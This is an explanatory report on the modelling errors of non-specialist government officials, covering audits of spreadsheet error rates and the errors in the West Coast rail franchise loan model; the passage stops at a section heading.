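# Non-specialist officials running their own models, and the errors that follow

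## Who builds models in government, and what can go wrong?

Governments depend on estimates to budget for benefits, decide how many teachers to train and divide a fixed sum between police forces. Most of these estimates come from models. A model is any calculation that turns data and assumptions into an estimate or forecast, whether it fills one spreadsheet or takes a team years to program. Specialists build the best-known models, but public servants without specialist training also build models or rerun ones that a colleague left behind. Ordinary office software now lets them attempt work that once needed a statistician. The National Audit Office examined how British government departments manage their models and concluded in *Financial modelling in government* (2022) that errors in them had directly caused significant losses of public money and delays to critical programmes.

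### A model in one line

Suppose a ministry plans a grant to help households insulate their homes, and an official has to say what the first year will cost. The model is one line long:

cost = eligible households × take-up × payment

With 40,000 eligible households, a take-up of 60% and a payment of £500, the answer is £12 million.

HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013), which followed the collapse of a rail franchise competition, divides a model into inputs, processing and outputs. In the grant example, the 40,000 is data, perhaps from a property register. The £500 is a policy choice. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody has applied yet, and it is the main source of uncertainty. At 45% the grant costs £9 million, and at 75% it costs £15 million. The Treasury defines an output to include the model's risks and limitations as well as its key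 figures, so £12 million on its own is an incomplete output.

### Analysts and everyone else

Professional analysts in the British civil service belong to a cross-government network called the Analysis Function, which lists seven professions: actuaries, economists, geographers, operational researchers (who apply mathematics to planning and logistics), social researchers, statisticians and analytical data scientists. A non-specialist official is a public servant who produces or runs analysis without professional training in statistics, economics or modelling. Examples are the policy adviser who costs the insulation grant and the benefits office manager who forecasts next month's caseload. Finance staff are a borderline case, because an accountant may know budgets thoroughly but never have had to estimate what share of eligible people will claim a grant or benefit.

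The civil service employs few analysts. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser* (2025) shows 2,910 economists and 1,140 operational researchers in March 2025, compared with 11,375 people in finance and 303,765 in operational delivery, the staff who run public services. The Policy Profession's *About us* page lists more than 34,865 members in 2024, about twelve policy officials for every economist. The profession has grown by 118% since March 2016, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers*.

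Job titles are only a rough guide to officials' skills. Another Cabinet Office table lists 1,015 operational delivery staff and 185 policy staff in posts within the analysis function. The recorded profession describes the post, not the qualifications of the person in it, so a policy adviser may have a doctorate in statistics.

Nobody seems to have counted the models that non-specialists build. The National Audit Office put the number of models in government in the thousands, but departments keep registers only of the "business-critical" ones, where an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. Seventeen departments had 962 of these in 2021, and the Ministry of Defence had the most, with 189. The auditors counted them by department, not by who built them, and the Analysis Function has a limited view of modelling across government. A one-line grant costing would rarely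 qualify for a register. Any claim that non-specialists are building more models than they used to therefore rests on the spread of the tools.

Why non-specialist officials build their own models is partly a matter of inference. Deadlines are the obvious reason. A minister wants a cost by the end of the day, the analysts have a queue, and the official already has software that can produce a figure. Officials in several departments told the National Audit Office that the people who commission models sometimes allow too little time and money for proper checks, even when professionals are working on important models. Departments also said they struggled to find people with the skills to review such models independently. If analysts are too scarce to check the most important models, few will be free to build small ones.

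### From cells to agents

For about four decades that tool has been the spreadsheet, in which the user types numbers into cells and writes formulas that refer to other cells. Britain's housing ministry still uses one to value its Help to Buy loans, which are worth billions of pounds, as The Stack reported in *UK housing ministry relies on spreadsheet to value billions of pounds*. The auditors flagged a significant risk of material misstatement, including from errors in the modelling.

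Point-and-click tools let users run an analysis from menus without writing code. Statistics packages such as SPSS have worked this way for decades, and newer machine-learning software lets users build a forecast by dragging boxes across a screen. Users need to understand less than they would with a spreadsheet, where whoever writes the grant formula must at least know that it multiplies three things together. With a point-and-click tool, a user can pick "linear regression" from a menu and get coefficients and a forecast from almost any columns of numbers, suitable or not.

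An AI assistant is a large language model (a program that generates text and computer code) that a person directs in conversation, either as a standalone tool or within a program such as Excel. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the one most British officials have encountered. An AI agent is a large language model that carries out a whole task itself, writing and running code over many steps. An official can give an agent a file of household records, ask what a grant will cost and receive a finished forecast without choosing the method or knowing that there was more than one.

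Access to these tools has spread quickly. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial that gave Copilot to 20,000 British officials in the last three months of 2024. The benefits department made a free version available to all its staff in April 2025 (DWP, 2026). HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, bought 32,000 licences, planned for 50,000 in 2026 and required staff to take a 90-minute training session before receiving one, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. By April 2026 it was rolling out 29,000 licences and preparing to switch on agents, according to Horton's *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences* (2026). Coding tools are also arriving, though in limited numbers. CDDO's *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government* (2026) offered public bodies licences of up to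 six months for GitHub Copilot, Claude and others.

Other governments are doing the same. The Abu Dhabi Government (2026) announced in July that it had 35,000 Copilot licences across its public sector. Australian federal bodies pay for at least six AI suites (iTnews, *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites*). In the United States, the federal purchasing agency signed deals in 2025 that offered every agency ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 a year, and Gemini for 47 cents (Hill, 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*).

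Officials who have a Copilot licence don't necessarily build models with it. In the 2024 trial, about 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once in a given month, but no more than 23% used it in Excel, compared with a peak of 71% in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program. DWP's interviewees seldom mentioned data analysis, and the few who found Copilot helpful for it were professional data analysts who wanted to write code faster. The early evidence is therefore mostly about emails and meeting notes. It is also old for this technology, since fieldwork for both studies ended by March 2025.

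Official licence counts also leave out some of the activity. Hill's think tank, Re:State, surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025 and found that 30% used AI at work. Of those, 59% (nearly 18% of all respondents) at least sometimes used tools their department had not supplied. According to Hill, HMRC's first chief AI officer admitted being unable to track what the department was using.

The people who now have these tools vary widely in experience. InnovateUS, which trains American public servants, surveyed more than 106,000 of them before its courses. It found that 51% had never used generative AI, and that 19% of those non-users were unsure whether their employer allowed it (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for a beginner's course are not a random sample, so the true share of novices may well be lower. In DWP's trial, 89% of users taught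 themselves at least partly by trying things out. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported in November on a small survey of 130 public sector staff in Scotland, which found AI in everyday use and an average trust score of 4.5 out of 10.

### Four ways to get the grant wrong

Go back to the £12 million. It can go wrong in four ways, and only one of them is a mistake in the mechanics.

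A *slip* is a mistake in entering data, writing a formula or moving a file. Suppose a model lists household counts in nine rows, one per region, but the formula adds up only eight. The total leaves out five thousand households, and the cost comes to £10.5 million, which looks as plausible as the correct figure. Typing 6% instead of 60% would give £1.2 million, which somebody would probably question. A professional services firm told the Treasury's reviewers that a typing error in a prose document is unlikely to change its whole meaning, but that one in a model could have profound consequences.

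A *method-data mismatch* occurs when a calculation is correct but the data do not meet the method's assumptions. Suppose take-up of an older grant was 40%, 50% and 60% in its first three years, and the official has the software extend the trend. A straight line gives 90% in year six, at a cost of £18 million, and 110% in year eight, which is more households than exist. The line assumes that take-up grows by the same amount every year, but take-up cannot exceed 100%. An official who stops at year six sees no obvious sign of the error. Real cases can be just as hard to notice. The National Audit Office found that HS2 Ltd, the company building Britain's new high-speed railway, calculated its contingency budget with a method better suited to a programme at a much later stage. The sum could not absorb the cost increases that came as the design grew more detailed.

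*Misreading* means taking a correct output to mean something it does not. The £12 million is a middle estimate. A reader who treats it as a maximum will set the budget at that amount. If take-up is as likely to be above 60% as below, that budget has an even chance of running short.

The last kind, *selective reporting*, means presenting one of many possible analyses because of the answer it gave. The official looks up four comparable grants, with take-up of 45%, 60%, 70% and 75%, and gets cost estimates of £9 million, £12 million, £14 million and £15 million. The minister has £10 million to spend, so the official puts only the £9 million estimate in the briefing. The official need not be dishonest to do this, since it is easy to persuade oneself that the cheapest precedent was also the most similar. An AI assistant increases the temptation, because the official can get another version of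 the analysis by typing one more sentence.

A colleague who redid the sums would find the slip. The same colleague would confirm the other three figures to the penny.

### From the screen to the minister

The Treasury's review distinguishes the people who build a model from those who run it and interpret the results, and from the "customers" who use the results to make decisions. A non-specialist working alone to cost a grant does the first two jobs and may well draft the advice too. This removes the handovers at which a second person might have asked where the 60% came from.

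The official's £12 million figure should come with a note that the take-up rate is from another scheme and that the cost could be anywhere from £9 million to £15 million, but the official may never write it. When the National Audit Office looked at 12 case studies in four departments and asked why models lacked an analysis of uncertainty, modellers and commissioners blamed the software, the time it would take and a lack of demand from the people who use the figures.

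If there is a note of the model's limitations, it may next be lost in the email to the team leader. "About £12 million" is quicker to write than a range, and the auditors found that modellers often presented only a best estimate even when they had worked out the uncertainty. The figure then goes into a budget table, where each cell holds one number. Departments typically send the Treasury a best estimate without a range, and the Treasury does not routinely see the model behind it. The minister's briefing may then read "the scheme will cost £12 million". One research organisation acknowledged to the Treasury's reviewers that users sometimes just want a single figure. Under the UK Government's *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), however, whoever does the analysis is expected to pass on its limitations, whether or not they are an analyst.

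In their defence, modellers in many of the case studies said that users understood the uncertainty well, often because the two sides talked all the time. That is plausible for a team leader at the next desk, but much less so for a minister who sees the results only after they have passed through several documents. Officials can also give senior readers a range. When they estimated the losses on three Covid loan schemes in March 2021, they gave a weighted figure of £19.8 billion, with a low case of £14.6 billion and a high case of £25.4 billion. A reader who saw only the weighted figure would not have known that the low and high cases were almost £11 billion apart.

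All of these failures also occur in models run by specialists. Professional analysts ran most of the business-critical models in the 12 case studies. In one department's 2020–21 accounts, the National Audit Office found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models, although the modelling teams had already reviewed their own calculations. The department corrected both errors before it published the accounts. A model's failure is therefore evidence about non-specialists only if the record shows who built and ran it.

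## How often do spreadsheets contain errors?

Most large spreadsheets contain at least one error, although only a small share of their cells, called the cell error rate, are wrong. If two of a spreadsheet's 200 formulas are wrong, its cell error rate is 1%, and it still counts as faulty. The evidence comes from field audits of spreadsheets already in use and from laboratory studies in which people build a spreadsheet from a set problem. Nearly all of it concerns mistakes that an inspector can find by reading cells, rather than methods that don't suit the data, misreading or selective reporting.

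### Audits of spreadsheets in use

Britain's HM Customs and Excise, which later became part of HMRC, had been auditing taxpayers' spreadsheets since 1985, according to *Is this spreadsheet a tax evader?* (Butler, 2000). Businesses used these spreadsheets to work out what they owed, so the results describe businesses' errors, not the department's. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that in figures from 1992, 11% of 273 spreadsheets had an error large enough to require more tax, and that in a later campaign six out of seven did.

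The sample was only seven spreadsheets, which the officers did not choose at random, so it does not show that taxpayers had become more careless. Under the department's procedure, auditors could stop early if errors seemed unlikely or unimportant, so only a small, risky-looking subset got a detailed inspection. HMRC was still choosing its targets by the amount of tax at risk when *Spreadsheet Risk* described its methods in 2007.

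Accountancy and consulting firms also audit spreadsheets for paying clients. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pooled audits by Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Mercer with the seven customs cases and three other spreadsheets, and reported errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets. This is the best-known figure in the field, but it depends heavily on which audits are included. Panko's table from 2000 included older audits and gave an error rate of 24% across 367 spreadsheets. Panko later excluded those audits because their methods probably missed most errors. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removed the largest sample.

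The most fully documented audits come from a group at Dartmouth College in the United States. For *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) trained students and recent graduates to inspect 50 working spreadsheets. The auditors ran two error-checking programs and then read the remaining formulas themselves. They found errors in 47 of the 50, affecting 1.79% of 270,722 formulas.

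In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008), the same team then examined 25 spreadsheets from two consultancies, a financial firm, a manufacturer and a college. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet separately, then went through every suspicious cell with the person who had built it. They raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors, and nine of the spreadsheets had no errors.

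| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and Excise, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Enough to require more tax |
| Customs and Excise, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Enough to require more tax |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Mercer | 30 | 100% | Issues raised on a first draft |
| Powell and colleagues, first audit | 50 | 94% | Wrong formulas or data, and numbers typed into formulas |
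| Powell and colleagues, second audit | 25 | 64% | Errors confirmed with the builder |

### Spreadsheets built in the laboratory

Auditors never know how many errors they missed. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by setting a written exercise with a known answer. In one exercise, which Panko designed to need almost no specialist knowledge, participants calculate the cost of building two walls. A crew of two works three eight-hour days on each wall, so each wall takes 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Someone who forgets to multiply by the size of the crew gets 24 hours and halves the labour cost. Omissions like this made up 53% of the errors in one run of the exercise, while typing mistakes and clicks on the wrong cell made up 3%.

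Panko calculates an average cell error rate of 3.9% across 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people worked alone. The average is a rough guide, because rates in individual experiments range from about 1% to 17%. In Panko's earlier tally, which also covers people working in groups, 51% of the finished spreadsheets contained errors. Most of the finished spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells.

### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

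The step from a low cell error rate to a high share of faulty spreadsheets is simple probability. Let e be the chance that any one cell is wrong. The chance that it is right is 1 − e. If errors strike cells independently, the chance that all n cells are right is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times, which gives:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per cell, e, is 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. At the laboratory average of 3.9%, a spreadsheet with 50 cells has an 86% chance. The insulation grant spreadsheet, with three inputs and one formula, would have about a 15% chance at the laboratory rate.

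The formula rests on two assumptions that are often false for real spreadsheets. One is that every cell is a separate chance for error, but people copy most of their formulas. An official who copies one bad formula down 200 rows has made only one mistake, so n should be the number of original formulas. The median spreadsheet in the 50-spreadsheet audit had 1,294 formulas, of which only 105 or 193 were distinct, depending on which program counted them. At a 1% error rate, at least one error is practically certain with 1,294 cells, but the chance is 65% with 105.

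The formula also assumes that errors occur independently, but they cluster, so it overstates how many spreadsheets contain one. If the 117 errors in the second Dartmouth audit had been spread at random across 25 spreadsheets of equal size, on average fewer than one spreadsheet would have had no errors. In fact nine had none, and one had 44. Size explains some of this, since several of the spreadsheets were enormous. Working habits probably explain some of it too, as all five spreadsheets from one small consultancy were free of errors.

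An error also doesn't always change the final figure. If the grant formula points to last year's payment instead of this year's, and both are £500, the £12 million total is still correct until somebody changes the payment. Other errors are in side calculations that no other cell uses. Panko therefore applies the probability to cells in a chain of calculations, where a mistake in one cell carries into the next. Many working spreadsheets have no single chain. Powell and colleagues expected to find a few key outputs in each spreadsheet but often found hundreds or thousands of separate results.

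### The dispute over measurement

Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, examined the sources behind Panko's averages, which at the time showed errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and 5.2% of cells. Three of the seven sources were unpublished. Most of the seven gave little or no information about what counted as an error or how the auditors looked for them.

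The 5.2% average is the least reliable of these figures. It covers 43 spreadsheets, 30 of them from Mercer, where auditors raised "issues" about 6.9% of the distinct formulas. The other 13 spreadsheets average 1.3%. The Mercer spreadsheets were first drafts, which their builders went on to revise six times on average. Issues are also not necessarily errors. In the second Dartmouth audit, fewer than a third of the issues remained after a conversation with the builder.

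The Dartmouth team's own rate of 1.79%, from 50 spreadsheets, depends heavily on what counts as an error and how errors are counted. It includes hard-coding, which means typing a number into a formula where a reference to another cell should be. If an official types 0.6 into the grant formula instead of referring to the cell that holds the take-up rate, the result is right until that cell changes. Panko and most other researchers treat this as bad practice rather than an error in the result, and leaving it out lowers the rate to about 1%. Counting each mistake once, however many times the builder copied it, while still dividing by all the formulas, would lower the rate to 0.18%.

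Powell and colleagues also doubt that laboratory results carry over to offices. In a laboratory, one person builds a small spreadsheet in a short time and hardly uses it afterwards. Office spreadsheets are often large, several people work on them, and repeated use gives everyone more chances to notice errors. This is a good objection to applying the 3.9% figure to a department's main forecasting model. It is weaker for a policy adviser who works out the cost of a grant alone in an afternoon, since that task is quite close to the laboratory exercise.

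Panko replies that the Dartmouth auditors did not look hard enough. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets, whereas inspections that took about a person-week found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, add that the auditors never spoke to the builders, so they could easily miss a formula that looked tidy but calculated the wrong thing. In their own sample of student spreadsheets, 81 of 97 errors were in the builder's plan for a cell, not its execution. The Dartmouth team concedes that it sometimes passed a suspicious formula because nobody could confirm that it was wrong.

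The second audit partly meets the objection because it included interviews, and it found a smaller share of faulty spreadsheets. But it mostly ignored hard-coding, and its volunteers chose which of their own spreadsheets to submit, presumably not their worst. Inspectors also miss many errors even with plenty of time, so every audit's error count is a minimum.

The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. The slow and quick inspections both found errors in roughly 1% to 2.5% of cells in finished spreadsheets, when hard-coding is not counted as an error. Powell and colleagues would not endorse any single figure, and they are right not to, given these samples. But they do not think errors are rare, and even in their more favourable sample, 16 of the 25 spreadsheets had at least one.

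### Do the errors lead to bad decisions?

Of the 117 errors that Powell and colleagues confirmed, 47 had no effect on the spreadsheet's figures. The researchers corrected each of the others and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed. They could express the change as a percentage for 66 errors. It was under 10% for 47 of these and over 100% for four. About one in six of all confirmed errors therefore changed a figure by 10% or more. The largest error changed a figure by over $100 million.

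The researchers saw no sign that people take more care when more is at stake. A rota for doctors and nurses, where a mistake would have been obvious and harmless, was nearly perfect, while spreadsheets that a financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were hard to follow and prone to error. Asked what had kept them from doing better, spreadsheet builders most often cited time pressure.

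Errors that would make a spreadsheet unusable seem to be much rarer. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) puts the share of spreadsheets with "show stopper" errors at about 5%. Professional auditors interviewed in 2003 gave a similar 5% figure for "serious" errors, though they were estimating from experience rather than counting.

For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts, 13 of them in the public sector, whom they had found mainly through personal contacts. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors, and most could recall a case that led directly to a loss or a bad decision. Of the 44 whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 considered errors a significant threat to decisions. Those 25 were 71% of the 35 who used spreadsheets directly to inform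 decisions. Only five of the 13 public sector interviewees saw errors as a significant threat, compared with ten of 13 in private firms, though with numbers this small the difference may mean little.

Some of the others were not worried because they saw a spreadsheet as only background, which an experienced manager weighs against everything else. Many decisions also unfold over months, which gives people time to notice a wrong figure. And 96% of interviewees relied on a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the bottom line seems reasonable. But one mistake worth several million dollars passed many sniff tests before an analyst discovered it on the night of a board presentation, by what the analyst called "dumb, blind luck".

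An obvious weakness of asking managers about this is that they cannot report the effects of errors they never discovered. The reassuring answers also depend on somebody exercising judgement after the spreadsheet produces a figure. Caulkins and colleagues heard of cases where nobody did, such as programs that generated bills automatically. Government has many similar calculations, such as formulas that divide a fixed sum between police forces, where the output is more or less the decision.

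The interviews also revealed problems that no cell-by-cell audit would catch. Some interviewees described analysts who adjusted uncertain inputs until the result "made sense", which usually meant the result they preferred. At least eight said that important spreadsheets sometimes got less review than ordinary ones, because the work was confidential, the deadline was close or a senior person had done it alone. One government analyst often had as little as half an hour to build or change a spreadsheet.

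### Experience and confidence

Experienced builders make fewer errors, but still too many for their work to be safe to use unchecked. Panko reports that in the wall exercise, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, business students with little experience of building spreadsheets got 2.1% wrong, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience got 1.1% wrong. The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with only 17 people in the experienced group they would have struggled to detect one. A ratio of about two to one fits what Panko found in research on other skilled tasks. By the probability formula, halving the error rate from 2.2% to 1.1% lowers the chance of at least one error in 100 cells from 89% to 67%.

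These comparisons concern experience with spreadsheets, not training in statistics. They suggest that a policy adviser who has used Excel for years may build spreadsheets about as accurately as a trained economist, at least when both know the right formula, but they give no reason to think that the adviser will know it.

People who build spreadsheets are poor judges of their own accuracy. In a 1999 experiment that Panko describes, participants estimated the chance that they had made an error in the spreadsheet they had just built. Half of them put it at 10% or lower, and the average guess was 18%. In fact, 86% of the spreadsheets contained an error. When the researchers later told the class this and asked who thought they were among the 14% without an error, well over half raised their hands.

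Those participants were students, but people who build spreadsheets at work say much the same. In another unpublished study, developers said they did not see how their spreadsheet could contain an error after all the time they had spent testing it. Panko's explanation is that people remember the mistakes they fix and don't know about the ones they miss. This is plausible, because people fix many errors, which makes them feel thorough even if others remain. In experiments that recorded every error at the moment of entry, between 11% and 21% of cells had errors, far more than in most finished spreadsheets.

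By contrast, Powell and colleagues found that many spreadsheet builders were not especially surprised to hear of an error. Some already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer was close enough. They may have been right, but people who rely on the figure can't disagree with that judgement unless the builders tell them about it.

### Recent claims

In August 2024 a press release appeared under the headline *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2024), reviewed 122 journal and conference papers and audited no spreadsheets. Its introduction cites the 94% from earlier work, where it was an average from a few dozen selected spreadsheets, and refers to "faults", not critical errors. The headline therefore presented an old figure as a new finding about business spreadsheets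 in general and made the errors sound more serious.

A user study from August 2026 can be misread in a similar way. *Kale* (2026), which presents a new spreadsheet system, tested people on tasks built around known hazards, such as sorting. For four of the hazards, between 30% and 83% of attempts in an ordinary spreadsheet program went wrong. The paper calls these rates "orders of magnitude" larger than Panko's 3.9%, but even the highest is only about 21 times as large, which is one order of magnitude. The rates also aren't directly comparable, because *Kale* measured failures on tasks designed to cause trouble, while Panko's figure is for errors per ordinary cell. The results do show that some everyday operations are far riskier than typing a formula.

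*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026), the newest large collection of cases that went badly wrong, classifies 121 publicly reported incidents from 1995 to 2026. Wrong formulas, data-entry mistakes and mishandled data account for 71 of them and appear in every period. The collection cannot show how often spreadsheets fail, because nobody knows how many were in use without incident, and errors that people caught in time or never noticed do not make the news. The number of cases is higher since 2020, but this does not show that spreadsheets are getting worse, because the count also depends on what the press reports and how hard the compilers search. Thorne and Collins argue that how much an organisation depends on a spreadsheet matters more than the size of the error, which is rarely what turns it into a disaster.

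## What went wrong in Britain's West Coast rail franchise competition?

In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that First would take over the trains between London and Glasgow from Virgin. Seven weeks later it cancelled the decision, after finding errors in a model and in how officials had set a key figure. The cancellation prompted the Treasury's 2013 review of government models.

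The case is unusually well documented. The Laidlaw Inquiry (2012) interviewed officials, advisers and bidders, and had the accountants Ernst & Young test the model. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. Sam Laidlaw, the business executive who led the inquiry, was not a complete outsider because he sat on the department's board, and the department told the inquiry not to question officials about personal blame. The inquiry's findings were still critical of the department.

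### Why the department wanted a loan

A rail franchise is a contract to run trains on a set of routes for a fixed period. The West Coast operator would keep the ticket revenue, which came to £720 million in 2009–10, and pay the department an agreed sum each year for 13 years and four months. If the department judged every bid deliverable, the bidder offering the most money would normally win.

The Laidlaw Inquiry explained that a franchise operator is a separate company with little money of its own, so it can fail without ruining its parent. This gives bidders a reason to promise too much. An operator that had overestimated passenger growth could earn profits for several years, then default once the payments it had promised exceeded its revenue. The department had recently seen National Express's East Coast franchise collapse.

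One of its main protections was a "subordinated loan facility", money that the bidder's parent company had to commit, with a third-party guarantee, to cover the operator's losses. The parent would forfeit this money if the operator failed. Too small a loan would leave taxpayers exposed, but bidders would offer lower payments or drop out if the required loan was too large. National Express had provided £40 million for the East Coast in 2007.

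### A model built for another job

The new franchise contract also shared the risk of a recession. If GDP fell more than 5% below the contract's forecast, the department would cover 80% of the resulting loss of revenue, and if it rose more than 5% above, the operator would hand over 80% of the gain.

To test these terms, the department built the GDP Resilience Model, which contained 500 scenarios for economic growth over the life of the franchise. For each scenario, the model estimated the operator's revenue and compensation, and then whether the operator would default, given assumptions about how companies behave when they are losing money. The department was willing to accept a default rate of 4.4%, meaning that the operator defaulted in 22 of the 500 scenarios.

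When the department invited bids in January 2012, it had no method for deciding how large a loan to demand and no time to build a model to do it, so it reused the resilience model. Officials would adjust a bid's revenue and costs to what they considered realistic, then run the bid through the 500 scenarios without a loan. If, say, 40 scenarios ended in default, they would add a loan and run the model again, raising the loan until no more than 22 defaulted.

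Neither investigation could establish exactly who decided this. Members of the project team knew early on that the model had a different purpose, and feared that bidders who saw it would challenge its assumptions. Bidders instead received a one-page table called the "ready reckoner", which summarised the model's results for a bid with a 5% profit margin.

Suppose officials thought that such a bid was too optimistic by £260 million in total. If the excess was spread evenly over the franchise, the first £160 million needed no loan, and the bidder had to cover 60% of the other £100 million with a loan of £60 million. If the excess came towards the end, only the first £70 million was exempt, and the loan rose to £114 million. Bidders did not know what adjustments officials would make, so they could not reliably predict their loans.

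The department had some reason to reuse the model, since both jobs involved asking how often an operator would fail in a weak economy. But the original job required a count of defaults, while the new one required the size of a loan. The choice of which year's prices to use probably had little effect on the count, since an operator that fails has failed in any year's prices, but it had a large effect on the size of the loan.

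### 2010 prices read as cash

A cash, or nominal, amount is the number of pounds paid in a given year. A real amount removes the effect of inflation by using the prices of a single year. The resilience model converted cash amounts to 2010 prices and never converted the results back, but officials read the results as cash.

Suppose that an operator needs £100 million, in 2010 prices, to survive a bad year 14 years later. If prices rise by 3% a year, the cash it needs is:

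£100 million × 1.03^14 ≈ £151 million

A parent company's commitment of £100 million in cash would cover only about two-thirds of the shortfall. If the bad year came after five years, the operator would need £116 million, so the size of the error depends on when the money runs out.

Ernst & Young put the understatement at about 50%, which fits the example if it means that the correct loans were about 50% larger than the calculated ones. The National Audit Office reported that the £252 million figure for one bidder, First, should have been around £355 million, or 41% more. The comparison is inexact because the lower figure came from the ready reckoner and the higher one from the model itself.

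Officials mistook 2010 prices for cash amounts, according to both the Laidlaw Inquiry's technical explanation and the auditors. One of the inquiry's formal findings wrongly describes the error the other way round.

This was a misreading, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed it. Checking the units of the model's inputs and outputs would have been more likely to.

### Two elasticities

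The other technical flaw concerned how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. An elasticity measures this response. In the form used in the rail industry:

revenue = forecast revenue × (actual GDP ÷ forecast GDP)^elasticity

If GDP is 5% below forecast, an elasticity of 1.4 gives 0.95^1.4 ≈ 0.931, a revenue loss of 6.9%. An elasticity of 1.8 gives 0.95^1.8 ≈ 0.912, a loss of 8.8%. On annual revenue of £720 million, the losses are about £49.9 million and £63.5 million. A 5% profit margin on that revenue is £36 million, and the operator would get no compensation until GDP fell further.

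Both elasticities came from the *Passenger Demand Forecasting Handbook*, a guide to estimating rail demand. Version 4.1 implied 1.8 and version 5 implied 1.4. The department used 1.4 in the resilience model, but it told bidders in its guidance that it would use 1.8 to adjust their revenue forecasts. A diagram in the appendices to the Laidlaw Inquiry shows both values as inputs to the same loan calculation.

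Using both elasticities made bids look safer than using either one throughout. If GDP grew by 30% over the franchise, an elasticity of 1.8 would imply revenue growth of about 60%, compared with 44% for an elasticity of 1.4. The adjusted bids included the faster growth, but the model tested them against recessions using the lower elasticity.

The choice of 1.4 was deliberate. A senior investment committee approved it in December 2011, knowing that operators would be more likely to fail if the true value was higher. An internal paper, probably from January 2012, warned that a higher value would require loans that bidders were unlikely to be able to provide. The department adopted version 5 of the handbook for its general guidance in August 2012. The flaw was the inconsistency, which may also have led bidders to believe that the model used 1.8.

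Ernst & Young estimated that with an elasticity of 1.8, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large to meet the 4.4% target. With the loans the department requested, the default rate could have been about 30%, or 150 of the 500 scenarios instead of 22. These estimates hold only if 1.8 was the right elasticity, and neither investigation decided which value was right.

The inquiry also found two smaller errors that made the loans too large. The model used a GDP forecast a year older than the one in the draft contract, and it did not match the contract's rule on how much liquidity an operator had to keep.

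### The committee sets its own figures

Officials stopped following the model, so even a perfect one would not have produced the right loans. In its February guidance, the department had told bidders that it would use the resilience model to set the loan. On 19 June the contract award committee, a group of senior officials, chose to use the ready reckoner instead, because bidders had seen it. The ready reckoner gave £72 million for Virgin, compared with about £90 million from the model. The project team leader told both bidders what to expect.

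On 22 June Atkins, the department's technical adviser, noticed that First had assumed higher passenger revenue in the first year than the department had forecast. After looking at First's evidence, Atkins advised accepting about two-thirds of the difference and applying it to every bid. This raised First's loan and reduced Virgin's to zero.

The committee met again on 27 June to set the amounts. According to the National Audit Office, the calculations gave £252 million for First and nothing for Virgin. The committee settled on £190 million for First, including £50 million that First had already offered, and £40 million for Virgin.

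The inquiry interviewed all 14 people who attended but could not establish exactly how they had reached these figures. They had discussed whether a larger loan would drive First out of the competition, and whether it made sense to ask so much of First and nothing of Virgin when the two bids carried similar risks for the first ten years.

These were reasonable commercial questions, and officials should not follow a crude model blindly, but the department had promised bidders a particular method. The committee heard advice that it could use its discretion, and nobody at the meeting mentioned the guidance that contradicted this. Its decision lowered First's loan and raised Virgin's. The Laidlaw Inquiry called this inconsistent treatment but saw no evidence of bias against Virgin. It qualified that conclusion because it had been unable to search emails fully.

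Papers for more senior officials implied that the modelling had set the figures. A paper for the investment committee's meeting on 2 August gave First's loan as £190 million and said it was "calculated by reference to the 500 macro-economic scenarios", so that the chance of default was no higher than 4.4%. An earlier paper for the award committee had at least described the loan as reflecting "the view taken by the Department", but the investment committee's version did not include those words. The minister who approved the award received a similar account.

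The inquiry judged these statements inaccurate but made no finding on whether any official had been careless or dishonest. Either way, the minister could not have known that the figure had been chosen at a meeting, and the mention of 500 scenarios made the figure look far better tested than it was.

The modelling errors and the breach of process were separate failures. If the committee had followed the guidance exactly, it would have treated the bidders consistently but still asked for loans that were too small. The committee could also have overridden the result even if the modellers had fixed the price error. The department gave both kinds of failure as reasons for cancelling the competition, and the record does not show whether either alone would have been enough.

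Neither failure proves that the wrong company won. First had offered payments worth £5.5 billion in present value, £600 million more than Virgin, and both parent companies had agreed to provide the loans requested. The inquiry took no view on whether another bidder should have won.

### Skills, time and missed warnings

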